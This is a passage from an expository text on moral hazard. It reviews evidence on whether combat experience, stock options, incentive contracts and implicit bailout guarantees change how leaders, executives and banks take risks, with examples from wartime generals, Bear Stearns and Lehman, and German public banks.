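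Horowitz and Stam argue that military service makes people comfortable with using force, while combat also teaches them how much harm force does. Surveys offer some support: retired American officers who had been in combat were less sensitive to risk than those who had not, but took a stricter view of when force is appropriate. Leaders who had never served in the military started fewer disputes than those who had served without seeing combat, even though they knew less about combat, so ignorance of danger alone would not explain the pattern.

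The finding about combat depends on the statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, combat veterans started disputes in about 22 percent of their years in office, close to the 24 percent for leaders who had served without fighting and well above the 14 percent for those who had never served. Countries whose leaders have fought tend to differ in other ways, such as military power, and most of the gap between combat veterans and civilians disappears once the analysis adjusts for these differences. The adjustment is probably right, but the result is weaker evidence than a comparison of legislators whose children differ by luck.

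Political institutions also matter a good deal. When Horowitz and Stam separated harsh autocracies from other governments, service without combat made almost no difference outside the autocracies, and its effect was about 14 points larger inside them. Combat experience also went with more disputes in autocracies and in military regimes. Horowitz and Stam suggest that such regimes promote people whom violence has made more aggressive, while other systems screen them out. The data also fit the explanation Kant would have given, that these rulers don't answer to the people who bear the losses of war.

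The record of former rebels is evidence against the idea that personal danger makes leaders more cautious. Rebels usually face more danger than soldiers in a national army, because the state can imprison or kill them if they lose, and they usually lose. But leaders who had been rebels were 58 percent more likely to start a dispute, with a yearly chance of about 17 percent instead of 11. Examples include Fidel Castro and Mobutu Sese Seko. Former rebels were also more likely to start full-scale wars, but that difference is not statistically significant.

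The most likely reason is selection, since cautious people seldom join rebellions. Rebels who go on to lead a country have also taken a very large gamble and won, which may persuade them that force works. Horowitz and Stam checked whether the pattern arose because former rebels take office in turbulent times, but the result held when they allowed for recent civil wars, revolutionary governments and leaders who came to power through coups. The result also points to a weakness in Taleb's argument that bearing one's own losses weeds out reckless people. Rebellion kills many reckless people, but so few cautious ones take part that the survivors can still be unusually bold.

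### The general in the château

Generals, unlike presidents, can share the danger of the battles they order. In a popular image of the First World War, British generals lived in French châteaux far behind the line and sent men to die in conditions they had never seen. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister for the last two years of the war, helped spread this image in his memoirs.

The historians Frank Davies and Graham Maddocks challenged it in their book *Bloody Red Tabs* (1995), which lists 78 generals of Britain and its empire who died as a result of active service. Buckham, in a review of the book, considers the research comprehensive but warns that Davies and Maddocks set out to prove a thesis. Bourne, in *Lions led by donkeys*, identifies 1,253 generals who held permanent posts on the Western Front, and 78 deaths would be 6.2 percent of that number.

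That percentage is a little too high, because the 78 include men who died at Gallipoli, in Mesopotamia and at sea. According to StrategyPage's *Short Rounds*, 58 of them died on the Western Front. Those 58 are 4.6 percent of Bourne's total, or about one general in 22.

*In the Line of Duty*, from the Commonwealth War Graves Commission (CWGC), gives a much higher figure. It states that 18 percent of British generals lost their lives, although it too counts 78 deaths. Both numbers could be right only if Britain had had about 430 generals. The 18 percent probably includes the wounded and captured. A contributor to the Great War Forum notes that *Bloody Red Tabs* covers another 146 generals, most of them wounded and a few taken prisoner. Adding them to the 78 gives 224, or 17.9 percent of Bourne's total. CWGC also compares its 18 percent with a casualty rate for the whole army that includes wounded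 and captured men.

About 11 percent of everyone who served in the British Army during the war died, according to the economists Roy Bailey and Timothy Hatton and the historian Kris Inwood. Generals on the Western Front were therefore safer than the average soldier, though the comparison is rough because many of them held the rank for only part of the war. But CWGC reports that small-arms fire, usually from snipers, killed 28 percent of the 78, which means those men had gone within rifle range. In February 1915, a ricocheting bullet, apparently fired from about 1,000 yards away, fatally wounded Brigadier-General John Gough while he was inspecting the line with a battalion of the Rifle Brigade.

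The danger was much greater for junior generals. StrategyPage counts 151 British and Commonwealth generals who died from any cause during the war, 111 of them brigadiers, the lowest rank of general. No commander of a British corps or army on the Western Front was among the 78. The château image is therefore unfair to the brigadiers, but the men who planned the great offensives were fairly safe. A count of dead generals can't show whether safety made them careless with other men's lives.

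Commanders had good reasons to move back from the front. *Leaders* (Costa, 2011), a study of the Union Army in the American Civil War, notes that the range and density of firearms had already made it close to suicidal for a general to lead a charge. Armies had also grown too large for one man to see. Ulysses S. Grant used the telegraph to gather intelligence, call up reinforcements and coordinate distant forces, and by 1914 commanders relied on the telephone as well. A general in a forward trench could see only a few hundred yards of the battle, and his headquarters might not be able to find him.

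In October 1915, after three British division commanders had died in action within a week, Lieutenant-General William Robertson ordered corps and division commanders on the Western Front to keep out of danger. Making the repairman in Holmstrom's example bear risk only meant paying him more, but an army that exposes its generals to danger may lose the people it needs to run the battle.

### What leading from the front buys

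In the Civil War, fewer Union soldiers deserted from regiments that had lost more officers relative to enlisted men. Costa found this by comparing companies with similar death rates in battle, using the records of roughly 35,000 soldiers whose companies lost an average of 10 percent of their men to desertion. She takes this as evidence that leading by example works, although officers may also have been more willing to go forward in regiments whose men were already committed.

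The men of the Third Ohio regiment hated John Beatty, one of their officers, for court-martialing soldiers who left camp without permission, and they signed petitions for his resignation. He won their respect at the battle of Perryville, when he ordered them to lie down and remained standing himself under heavy fire.

Costa explains such cases with a theory of leadership in which followers can't judge the odds for themselves. If the officer goes forward, they infer that victory is possible or the danger is tolerable. That inference may be wrong, and in one version of the theory, the leader's example draws followers into an effort they would refuse if they knew the true situation. A brave officer can therefore get more of his men killed than a cautious one, even though people usually ask commanders to share the risk in the hope that fewer men will die.

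*Frontline Leadership*, a more recent study of 2.2 million Union soldiers, follows captains and their companies of about 100 men week by week. The researchers measured each captain's quality in weeks without combat and found that companies under better captains had fewer desertions in major battles. Evidence from nearly random changes of captain also supported this conclusion, so the captains themselves probably made the difference. The better captains also died more often, as one would expect if they led by example.

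Officers who shared the danger of battle with their men could still be better protected from other dangers, such as disease. Costa cites research on New York regiments in which disease killed 65 of every 1,000 enlisted men but only 23 of every 1,000 commissioned officers. Officers bought their own food, ate separately and had their own latrines at the other end of the camp. An officer who was brave under fire could thus have less reason than his men to worry about dirty water, though the figures don't show that officers neglected sanitation for this reason.

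Soldiers can resent officers who are visibly safer than they are. Costa mentions historians who found this resentment among American soldiers in the Second World War, and one who argues that officers' distance from the fighting may have made the American army less tactically skilled than the German one. Officers' safety would then harm an army by lowering morale and skill, even if the officers took no more risks with their men.

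None of these studies isolates the effect of a general's own safety on his soldiers' losses. Costa and *Frontline Leadership* measure desertion, and the captains they describe did not choose the battles. The British figures show how many generals died, but they don't compare the orders given by generals in danger with those given by generals who were safe.

Comparing the losses of exposed generals with those of safer ones would be hard. A desperate battle endangers the general and his men together, so exposed generals could appear to lose more soldiers even if exposure had made them more careful. Bold generals may also choose both to go forward and to attack. Robertson's order of 1915 comes close to a natural experiment because it changed the exposure of many commanders at once. But the armies, weapons and scale of the offensives were changing at the same time, so a simple count of losses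 before and after the order could not separate its effect from theirs.

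## Do managers take larger risks when their pay rewards gains more than it punishes losses?

Executives are easier to study than generals because large American companies must publish what they pay their top managers. Much of that pay has come in stock options, which reward success without a matching penalty for failure. Shue and Townsend (2017) report in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* that by the end of the 1990s, options made up about half of the pay of chief executives (CEOs) in the S&P 500 index of large companies. Companies cut back in the mid-2000s, but options still made up more than a fifth of CEO pay.

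### How an option pays

An executive's stock option is a right to buy the company's shares, usually at the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose that price is $100 and the manager can choose among three plans, each with two equally likely outcomes a year from now.

| Plan | Share price | Average share price | Option pays | Average option payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $110 either way | $110 | $10 | $10 |
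| Risky | $80 or $140 | $110 | $0 or $40 | $20 |
| Very risky | $50 or $170 | $110 | $0 or $70 | $35 |

Shareholders average $110 under every plan, but wider swings make the manager's option worth more, as they did for the bank owners' shares. Economists call this lopsided payoff "convexity."

Researchers use two measures, delta and vega, to describe how a manager's pay responds to the share price and its volatility. Delta is the change in the value of the manager's shares and options when the share price rises by 1 percent. Someone who owns 1,000 shares at $100 has a delta of $1,000. Vega is the change in value when the share price's yearly volatility, a measure of how widely the price swings, rises by 0.01, say from 0.30 to 0.31. Options have both. Ordinary shares have a delta, but researchers usually treat their vega as zero, even though shares in a company close to bankruptcy behave like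 options.

The economist Stephen Ross showed in 2004 that giving a manager more options does not always lead him to take more risk. Options also tie more of his wealth to the share price, and if he dislikes risk, he may respond by running the company more cautiously. Suppose he has $1 million outside the company and is as cautious as the bank owner who was indifferent between keeping her wealth and an even chance of doubling or halving it. With 100,000 options, the steady plan leaves him with $2 million. The risky plan leaves him with $1 million or $5 million, which he values as much as a certain $2.24 million, so he takes the risk. With 400,000 options, the steady plan leaves him with $5 million. The risky plan leaves him with $1 million or $17 million, which he values at only $4.12 million, so he chooses the steady plan. He switches from the risky plan to the steady one at 200,000 options.

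Options may also have no effect if the board watches the manager closely or if he can offset them with his own trades. So the theory doesn't even predict the direction of the effect.

Even if options do make managers take more risk, that would not necessarily be bad for shareholders. A manager's salary, reputation and savings often depend on one company, while its shareholders can spread their money over hundreds. Managers may therefore turn down risks that shareholders would like them to take, and a board may grant options to make them bolder. The options cause harm only if the added risk is a bad bargain for the shareholders or for someone else who bears the losses.

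### Choosing for other people

An executive risks other people's money under a contract that rewards some outcomes more than others. Experiments can separate the effect of risking others' money from the effect of the contract, starting with people who choose for somebody else and have no stake of their own.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, ran a large experiment with a random sample of the Danish population. When nobody could lose money, participants made the same choices for others as for themselves. When losses were possible, they took more risk for others. The researchers attribute this to people feeling a possible loss more keenly when it is their own. They regard loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, as an emotional bias. If they are right, some of the extra risk people take for others reflects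 better judgment.

Other experiments have had different results. *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), a review by Polman and Wu, describes some studies with a strong shift toward risk, some with no shift, and some with other results. In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between people's choices for themselves and for others. The results depended on what the decision was about and whether it was presented in terms of gains or losses. In medical decisions, for example, people tend to accept less risk for others than for themselves. In some experiments, people also take less risk for others when they feel responsible or have to account for their choice.

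Controlling other people's money therefore doesn't reliably make people reckless. This is less of a problem for the theory of moral hazard than it may seem, because someone with no stake escapes the losses but also gets none of the gains, and so has no selfish reason to gamble, while an executive with stock options does. A fair test has to vary what the decision-maker gains from success and loses from failure.

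### Loan officers under three contracts

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, ran such a test with professional loan officers from commercial banks. The officers assessed small-business loans in an emerging market, and the researchers randomly varied their pay among three kinds of contract. The first rewarded officers for making loans, whatever happened afterwards. The second rewarded them only for loans that the borrower repaid as agreed. The third gave larger rewards for repaid loans and penalized the officer for defaults.

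Some invented figures show how these contracts differ. Suppose an officer earns nothing for rejecting a loan. The first contract pays him $10 for every approval, so he approves everything. The second pays $10 if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise. He still approves everything, because even a loan with a one-in-ten chance of repayment earns him $1 on average. The third pays $10 for a repaid loan and takes $20 for a default, so he gains on average from approving a loan only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Only the third contract gives him a reason to read the file carefully, because nothing in it would change his decision under the other two.

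The results were close to this prediction. Officers with strong rewards and penalties put more effort into screening, and their lending was more profitable. The effect was weaker when the researchers limited the officers' liability, as one would expect, because an officer who can't lose money is nearly back under the second contract. It was also weaker when officers had to wait for their pay. Deferral, a popular remedy for reckless banking, probably made both the reward for careful work and the penalty for a bad loan feel more distant in this experiment.

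The researchers assigned the contracts at random, so bold officers could not have chosen the permissive ones. Cole and colleagues also measured the officers' personalities. Some traits affected how they screened loans, but risk-averse, optimistic and overconfident officers responded to financial incentives in much the same way as everyone else.

Officers under permissive contracts also rated loans as significantly less risky than other officers rated the same loans under pay for performance. They may have believed their ratings, or they may have chosen them to justify approvals. Either way, a bank that relied on those ratings would have thought its loans safer than they were. This result suggests that a bad incentive can produce something that looks very much like overconfidence, even though moral hazard and overconfidence can seem like competing explanations.

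The experiment is strong evidence about loan officers but weaker evidence about chief executives, who make fewer, larger decisions and have far more at stake in their companies than an officer has in a small loan.

### Options and risk in large companies

Companies tend to take more risk when their CEOs have more to gain from stock volatility, a sensitivity called vega. Coles, Daniel and Naveen found in *Managerial incentives and risk-taking* (2006) that firms whose CEOs had a higher vega invested relatively more in research and development and less in property, plant and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business, and borrowed more.

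The causation could run the other way. A drug company with promising but uncertain research might grant its CEO options because it wants the research to go ahead, and the company's risk would then rise even if the options had no effect on the CEO. Companies in risky businesses may also rely more on shares and options because their boards find it harder to judge a manager's effort. And confident CEOs may prefer companies that pay in options. Coles and colleagues found that pay and risk influenced each other, with riskier policies leading to pay with a higher vega and a lower delta. They tried to adjust for this feedback, but such adjustments can remove only the influences that researchers know how to model.

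Shue and Townsend dealt with the problem by looking at the timing of option grants instead of their size. Many boards set option pay for several years at once. Under a fixed-value plan, the CEO gets options worth the same amount each year of a cycle, which usually lasts two years. Since pay tends to rise over time, the grant usually jumps at the start of a new cycle. In those years the value of new options rose by about 15 percent more than in other years.

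Shue and Townsend predicted the start of each cycle from the length of the previous one, rather than using the actual start, because a CEO might negotiate an early raise just when the company's prospects were changing. For a CEO whose cycles started in 1990 and 1992, they predicted a new start in 1994, whatever happened to the company in the meantime. Different companies start their cycles in different years, so a boom or crash that affected all companies could not explain the results.

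They found that a 10 percent increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by about 3.8 percent. At a typical company, that would take volatility from 0.29 to about 0.30. When a new cycle was due under the schedule but the CEO's option pay did not go up, volatility showed no significant change. Product announcements and CEO departures were no more or less common in the years when a new cycle was due, so some other cycle at the company is unlikely to explain the result.

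The second method uses fixed-number plans, under which the CEO receives the same number of options each year. In one example, 28,128 options are worth $1 million when the share price is $100. If the price rises to $120, a CEO on a fixed-number plan gets another 28,128 options, worth $1.2 million. A CEO on a fixed-value plan gets only 23,440, worth $1 million. An industry-wide boom that neither CEO caused therefore raises option pay only under the fixed-number plan.

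This comparison assumes that the two kinds of company would otherwise have responded to the boom in the same way. Shue and Townsend checked this using years when the CEOs were on neither plan, and found no difference in how the companies responded. Across the two methods, they estimate that a 10 percent increase in new options raises volatility by 2.8 to 4.2 percent. The methods depend on quite different assumptions, so it would take two separate mistakes to produce such similar estimates.

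Nearly half of the increase came from borrowing. Debt makes shares more volatile even if the company changes nothing else. If a company has assets of 100 and no debt, a 10 percent fall in the value of its assets lowers the value of its shares by 10 percent. If it had borrowed 50 of the 100, the same fall would lower the value of its shares by 20 percent. CEOs who received 10 percent more in new options increased their companies' debt by about 1.3 percent. Shue and Townsend found no clear change in investment, but they note that accounting figures for investment are a poor guide to how risky a project is.

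More borrowing can put lenders at greater risk, but it can also reduce a company's tax bill, and the effect Shue and Townsend measured was moderate. According to Chicago Booth's *Should You Give Your CEO Stock Options?*, they think a moderate increase in options may be a good way to get a cautious executive to take bigger risks. A board that didn't want more risk would be making a mistake by granting more options.

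Two further results fit Ross's theory and the idea that opportunity matters. The effect of new options was three to five times as large when they made up a large share of the CEO's options. The effect also appeared to be about twice as large in finance and high technology, where executives have more ways to change a company's risk, but those estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

However, although option pay grew enormously in the 1990s, the overall volatility and borrowing of large public companies stayed roughly the same over the period Shue and Townsend studied. They suggest that other pressures may have made executives more cautious while options encouraged risk. That is possible, so nobody can infer the effect of options from the general trend.

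### When a company suddenly becomes more dangerous

Another way around the problem is to wait for a company's risks to change and see how managers respond, given the options they already hold. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) studied companies whose workers had been exposed to chemicals that scientists newly identified as carcinogens. The discovery put these companies at greater risk of lawsuits and new regulation. Boards responded by reducing managers' exposure to the company's risk, but managers' total holdings changed slowly, so for several years most of them still had incentives that dated from before the discovery.

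Managers with less convex pay did more to make their companies safer. They cut borrowing and research, built up cash and bought businesses in other industries. Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine published by the business school where Gormley worked, reported that options increase risk-taking overall.

Managers had no control over the discovery of a carcinogen, but their existing pay was not randomly assigned. Cautious people may have accepted jobs with fewer options and then reacted cautiously to bad news. The study therefore does more to rule out boards adjusting pay to risk than managers choosing jobs that suit their temperament.

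Whether a manager's caution is good depends on whose losses one counts. Shareholders can diversify by buying other shares, so they may gain little when a frightened manager buys an unrelated business. But a worker who later falls ill might benefit if the company has less debt and more cash to pay a claim.

Some managers take less risk when they are better protected from dismissal. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, by Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, cites research by Angie Low, which found that CEOs with a low vega, meaning their pay gained little value when the company's stock became more volatile, reduced risk after their companies gained stronger protection against hostile takeovers. A manager who gets little of the gain from a successful gamble may prefer a quiet life, and takeover protection lets him have one, even though moral hazard might lead one to expect more risk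 from managers who are harder to dismiss. The effect of protection from loss seems to depend on how much a person would earn if the risk paid off.

### An accounting rule and three answers

Before December 2005, American companies could usually grant stock options at the market price without recording them as an expense. A new accounting standard, FAS 123R, then required them to count the options' estimated value as a cost. Many companies granted fewer options or stopped altogether. They did so for accounting reasons rather than to change the CEO's appetite for risk, so the rule looks like a promising natural experiment.

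In *Stock options and managerial incentives for risk taking*, Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) studied a 2005 change in US accounting rules, FAS 123R, which required companies to record stock options as an expense. They found little sign that companies took less risk as their option grants fell. Their results don't support the view that companies use the convexity of options, which reward gains more than they punish losses, to correct managers' attitudes to risk.

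Carline and colleagues studied the same rule and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Companies affected by the rule reduced their total risk by 8 percent relative to other companies. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk* reports a similar response among oil and gas producers, which can hedge by fixing a price in advance for their future sales. Producers that had paid their CEOs in options hedged far more after the change, relative to those that had not used options and those that had already chosen to record options as an expense.

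Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison group. The rule applied to all companies at once, and Shue and Townsend criticize Hayes and colleagues for having no unaffected group to show how risk would have changed without it. The two later studies compared companies with others that the rule affected less. This is an improvement, but the less affected companies had chosen either not to depend on options or to account for them differently, and they may have differed in other ways too.

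A harder problem is that companies replaced the options with other stock awards. Many granted performance-vesting shares, which, much like options, pay nothing below a company performance target and more above it. By 2008, nearly 40 percent of equity awards had such conditions. A CEO who received these shares instead of options kept most of the incentive to gamble, so finding no change in risk would be weak evidence that options don't matter. Other companies granted more ordinary shares, which give a risk-averse CEO a reason to be careful. Risk might then fall because of the new shares, even if the options had never affected it. The replacement awards could therefore explain why one study found no effect and account for part of the effect in another.

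The effect sizes are at least compatible. If Shue and Townsend's estimates also hold for reductions, cutting new options by about 19 to 29 percent would lower volatility by 8 percent, and many companies cut their grants by more than that. But their estimates come from increases of 10 to 15 percent, and Ross's argument is a reason not to extrapolate far beyond that range. The studies of the accounting rule can't be fully reconciled without better information about what each CEO received instead of options. The evidence from the timing of grants is stronger and suggests a real but moderate effect.

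Most of these studies measure risk by the volatility of the share price, or by things that affect it, such as debt. This limitation matters more for disasters than for ordinary business. An executive who takes on a small chance of ruin in exchange for steady profits, like the hypothetical fund manager Oz, may look safe by this measure for years. A moderate effect on volatility therefore doesn't imply a moderate effect on the chance of collapse.

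### What the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman had already sold

Two investment banks collapsed in 2008 after years of excellent results. Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in March for a fraction of its former value, and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September. Their chief executives each lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak share price. Commentators, including the New York Times columnist Floyd Norris, took these losses as proof that pay could not have been the problem. They argued that no one would knowingly risk so much of his own money, so the executives must have misjudged the danger.

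Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, used the banks' regulatory filings to find how much each bank's top five executives in 2007 had taken out before the collapse. Nearly all of them had held senior positions since 2000. The table gives the results in millions of January 2009 dollars, excluding salaries. The net gains come from subtraction.

| 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns CEO | Bear Stearns top five | Lehman CEO | Lehman top five |
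|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 88 | 327 | 62 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | 289 | 1,106 | 461 | 850 |
| Holdings left after the collapse | 12 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 388 | 1,462 | 523 | 1,014 |
| Less holdings at the start of 2000 | 360 | 798 | 301 | 601 |
| Net gain | 28 | 664 | 222 | 413 |

Shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. Nine of the ten executives made money overall, and the tenth may appear to have lost money only because data from his earlier years are missing. Bebchuk and colleagues counted undisclosed bonuses as zero and probably overestimated what some Lehman executives owned at the start, so the true gains may have been larger.

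The bonuses rewarded results that did not last. In 2006 the committee that set pay at Bear Stearns cited record income and a 37 percent rise in the share price. Bear Stearns paid its top executives no bonus for 2007 and Lehman paid smaller ones, but neither bank recovered any bonuses from earlier years. Both banks made executives wait five years before selling shares they had received as pay, but long-serving executives could sell a new batch every year. Lehman's top executives sold about 23.5 million shares between 2000 and 2007 and still held 18.8 million in 2008 (both figures exclude an executive who had left).

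Managers' incentives depend on how much a risky decision would have added to their income in the good years and how much of their wealth it put at risk, so their net gain is not quite the right test. The Bear Stearns CEO started with $360 million and finished only $28 million ahead. If he had sold everything in 2000 and earned 2 percent a year above inflation, he would have gained about $62 million by 2008. The collapse therefore did cost him money, and he did not do well out of it.

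Suppose an executive is about to sell $50 million of shares and has another $500 million that he can't sell yet. A risky strategy would temporarily raise the share price by 10 percent this year, earning him an extra $5 million on the shares he sells. If the strategy also adds a 1 percent chance of wiping out his remaining shares, that costs him $5 million on average. He will therefore accept any added chance of ruin below 1 percent, although a shareholder who isn't selling gets nothing in return. His large holding keeps him from accepting much worse odds, but a risk just under 1 percent, repeated every year, adds up to nearly a one-in-ten chance of ruin over a decade.

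The executives' losses therefore do not rule out an incentive to accept too much risk, even if the executives had good reason to want their banks to survive. Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives did not see the collapse coming, because they would otherwise have sold the shares they were free to sell in 2007. But people can knowingly take a small risk of disaster without expecting it to happen, as most people who drive too fast do.

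The filings are enough to refute one argument for the executives' innocence, but they can't show that the incentives changed any decision, as Bebchuk and colleagues admit. Executives who saw no danger would have acted the same way under any contract, and some people care about things other than money. The study also covers only two banks, both of which failed, so it can't show whether bankers with different pay took fewer risks.

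Even if a full record showed that the executives sincerely thought their mortgage investments were safe, it might not settle whether they were merely mistaken or were influenced by their pay. The loan officers also had years of experience, yet they gave safer ratings to the same loans when their pay made approval attractive. Bankers who earn large bonuses from an investment may likewise have trouble seeing what is wrong with it.

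## Do banks that expect a rescue take larger risks?

When Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, its creditors lost nothing, because the US Federal Reserve helped finance its sale to JPMorgan. No law entitled them to that help, but many lenders had counted on it. Economists call this widespread expectation that the state will rescue an institution an implicit guarantee. The Stanford economist Darrell Duffie writes that creditors had competed to lend to the largest financial firms at very thin margins, apparently because they believed the government would not let those firms fail.

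### How an unwritten promise makes risk cheap

The small bank from the earlier examples owes 95 and holds 5 of its owners' money. The owners can choose a safe plan or a gamble that yields 115 or 80 with equal probability. Creditors who expected the gamble demanded a promised repayment of 110 without a guarantee and accepted 95 with one. Under an implicit guarantee, they have to guess whether a rescue will come. The table assumes that a rescue repays creditors in full and leaves the owners with nothing.

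| Chance of rescue if the gamble fails | Promise that creditors demand | Owners' average from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 2.5 |
| 20 percent | 105 | 5 |
| 50 percent | 100 | 7.5 |
| Certain | 95 | 10 |

If the chance of rescue is 20 percent, the owners break even. If it is 50 percent, they make more from the gamble than the 7 they would get from the safe plan if creditors trusted them to follow it. The state then pays 20 one time in four, so the guarantee costs it 5 on average, though this cost doesn't appear in any budget.

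Creditors who expect a rescue, like insured depositors, stop asking for more interest when the bank takes more risk. This can happen even if they don't approve of the gamble or know about it. The bank can then use its cheap money to outbid banks that nobody expects the state to save. Its growth makes a rescue even more likely.

The phrase "too big to fail" became popular after the rescue of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank then the seventh largest in the United States. Continental had bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from a small Oklahoma bank, Penn Square, which failed in 1982. In May 1984 Continental's lenders began withdrawing their money. Federal insurance covered deposits only up to $100,000, and most of Continental's funding came from foreign banks and large investors who were owed far more than that. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promised to protect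 all depositors and general creditors, whatever the amount.

In September the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised the national banks, indicated to Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest of them fail in a way that hurt depositors. Congressman Stewart McKinney said the country now had a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail." The protection did not cover shareholders. Continental's shareholders eventually lost everything and its top managers lost their jobs, so any encouragement to take larger risks had to come through the creditors.

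### Why a guarantee might make owners more careful

Owners also benefit from cheap borrowing, which they lose if the bank fails. Suppose creditors charge even a careful bank half a percentage point less because they expect a rescue. A bank with debts of 95 then saves 0.475 a year. If the owners expect this saving to continue indefinitely, it is worth 9.5 today at an interest rate of 5 percent. In the earlier example, owners chose safety once failure would cost them more than 6 in future profits (the bank's charter value), so this saving alone would be enough to stop them gambling.

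That holds only if a rescue costs the owners their bank, as it did at Continental.

A guarantee therefore has two opposing effects on a bank's risk-taking, and so does removing one. When a guarantee is removed, creditors start to charge for risk again, which should make the bank safer, but the owners have less to lose, which should make it riskier. These effects may come at different times. Owners lose the prospect of cheap funding on the day the government announces the change, but creditors have no reason to worry until they hold debts that the state won't repay.

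### German banks lose their guarantee

Germany provided a test in 2001. Until then, the law obliged local and state governments to stand behind the country's public banks, the savings banks and the Landesbanken. The savings banks belonged to municipalities and lent to nearby households and small firms. The Landesbanken were large wholesale banks owned by the federal states and the savings banks.

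Private banks complained to the European Commission that the guarantee was an illegal subsidy, and on July 17, 2001, Germany agreed to end it. Existing debts stayed guaranteed, as did new debts issued until July 2005 if they fell due by the end of 2015. The change comes close to a natural experiment because the public banks had opposed it and no banking crisis had prompted it.

*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) followed 87,702 business customers of the savings banks from 1996 to 2006. After 2001 the banks dropped their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's Z-score, an accounting measure of how far a firm is from bankruptcy, improved by 7.5 percent, and the average loan shrank by 17.2 percent. The remaining customers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest, although they were safer. These changes took place through the German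 recession of 2002 and 2003, when one would expect the quality of borrowers to fall.

The improvement was larger at savings banks that had lent to riskier firms under the guarantee. Moral hazard predicts this, although banks with unusually risky customers might have moved back toward the average anyway. Gropp and colleagues also compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. The savings banks became safer and the others became riskier, on a measure that combines a bank's capital with the steadiness of its profits. Part of that contrast may arise because firms that the savings banks turned away borrowed from the other banks instead, in which case the comparison counts the same bad loans twice.

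It is less clear that creditors caused the change. Savings banks were funded mainly by customer deposits, which deposit insurance still covered. After 2001 they relied more on deposits and less on other debt. The interest premium on their traded bonds rose from 45 to 51 basis points around the announcement, which Gropp and colleagues interpret as investors expecting more defaults. But bonds already on the market kept their guarantee, so investors had little reason to reprice them. Another explanation is that the new law frightened managers. Before 2001 a savings bank could not technically become insolvent, and the law stated explicitly that it could.

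The Landesbanken, by contrast, took more risk. In *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014) examined 1,578 large loans to German companies, most of them syndicated (made by several banks together). Before July 2001, firms that borrowed from Landesbanken were about as risky as firms that borrowed from other banks. Afterwards they were clearly riskier, yet the Landesbanken charged them 27 to 66 basis points less than other banks would have. The shift was strongest at the Landesbanken whose credit ratings were about to fall the most. They also kept larger shares of the loans on their own books, so they weren't simply passing the risk to others.

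Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the four-year transition. The Landesbanken knew that their cheap funding would end, so they had less future profit to protect. Until 2005, though, they could sell as many guaranteed bonds as investors would take, and they sold a great many. Some of the money went into vehicles that bought mortgage securities and financed them with short-term debt. By 2006, seven Landesbanken sponsored 8.4 percent of the world market in such debt. One of them, Sachsen LB, needed a rescue the following year.

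A simpler explanation is that these banks had more money to lend. A bank that borrows billions while it still can may have to cut its rates and accept weaker borrowers to lend it all out. The Landesbanken facing the biggest downgrades also increased their bond sales the most, so the data can't show whether they made riskier loans because they had less to lose or because they had more cash to lend.

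| | Savings banks | Landesbanken |
|---|---|---|
| Main funding | Customer deposits, still insured | Bond markets, still guaranteed until 2005 |
| Borrowers studied | Small and medium-sized local firms | Large companies with syndicated loans |
| Prospect of rescue afterwards | Weaker for any single small bank | Still strong, because of size and state ownership |
| Borrowers' risk after 2001 | Fell | Rose |
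| Interest charged | Rose by 46 basis points | Fell relative to other banks |

The third row may matter most. The average savings bank had assets of €1.8 billion. Gropp and colleagues chose small banks because a very large bank that loses a written guarantee may keep an implicit one. Fischer and colleagues describe the Landesbanken as being in that position. The change of 2001 replaced their strong guarantee with a weaker one, so their case is poor evidence of how a large bank behaves when nobody will save it.

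The last piece of German evidence also concerns savings banks, and size can't explain it. In *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* (2013), Körner and Schnabel conclude that savings banks took more risk after 2001. They argue that the Landesbanken passed on their higher funding costs through the public banking network, which reduced the savings banks' charter value, and that the savings banks responded by taking more risk. This finding and an average improvement could both be true if savings banks became safer overall but less so where their Landesbank was in trouble. But Gropp and colleagues found safer borrowers in the regions with the most heavily downgraded Landesbanken, so the two studies still conflict on that point.

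The German case does show that the way a guarantee ends matters. Four years of notice gave the Landesbanken time to borrow heavily while their new debt was still guaranteed, and Fischer and colleagues advise governments against long transitions.

### The American bailout of 2008

In October 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Its largest scheme for banks invested $205 billion. Banks had to apply, and regulators rejected some. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, collected the applications by hand and compared approved banks with similar banks that were rejected.

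Approved banks lent to riskier people but did not lend noticeably more than refused banks. Compared with refused banks, their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the yield on their average loan, a sign of its risk, rose by 23.1 percent. They also bought more risky securities, such as mortgage bonds without government backing, and held fewer Treasury bonds.

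Regulators could easily miss this shift, because most of it took place within asset classes. If the rules require the same capital for every ordinary home mortgage, a bank can replace a loan of twice the borrower's income with a loan of five times the borrower's income and keep the same capital ratio. The new loan earns more interest but is more likely to default. The approved banks' ratio of capital to assets improved by 13.6 percent relative to refused banks, while their estimated default risk rose by 21.4 percent.

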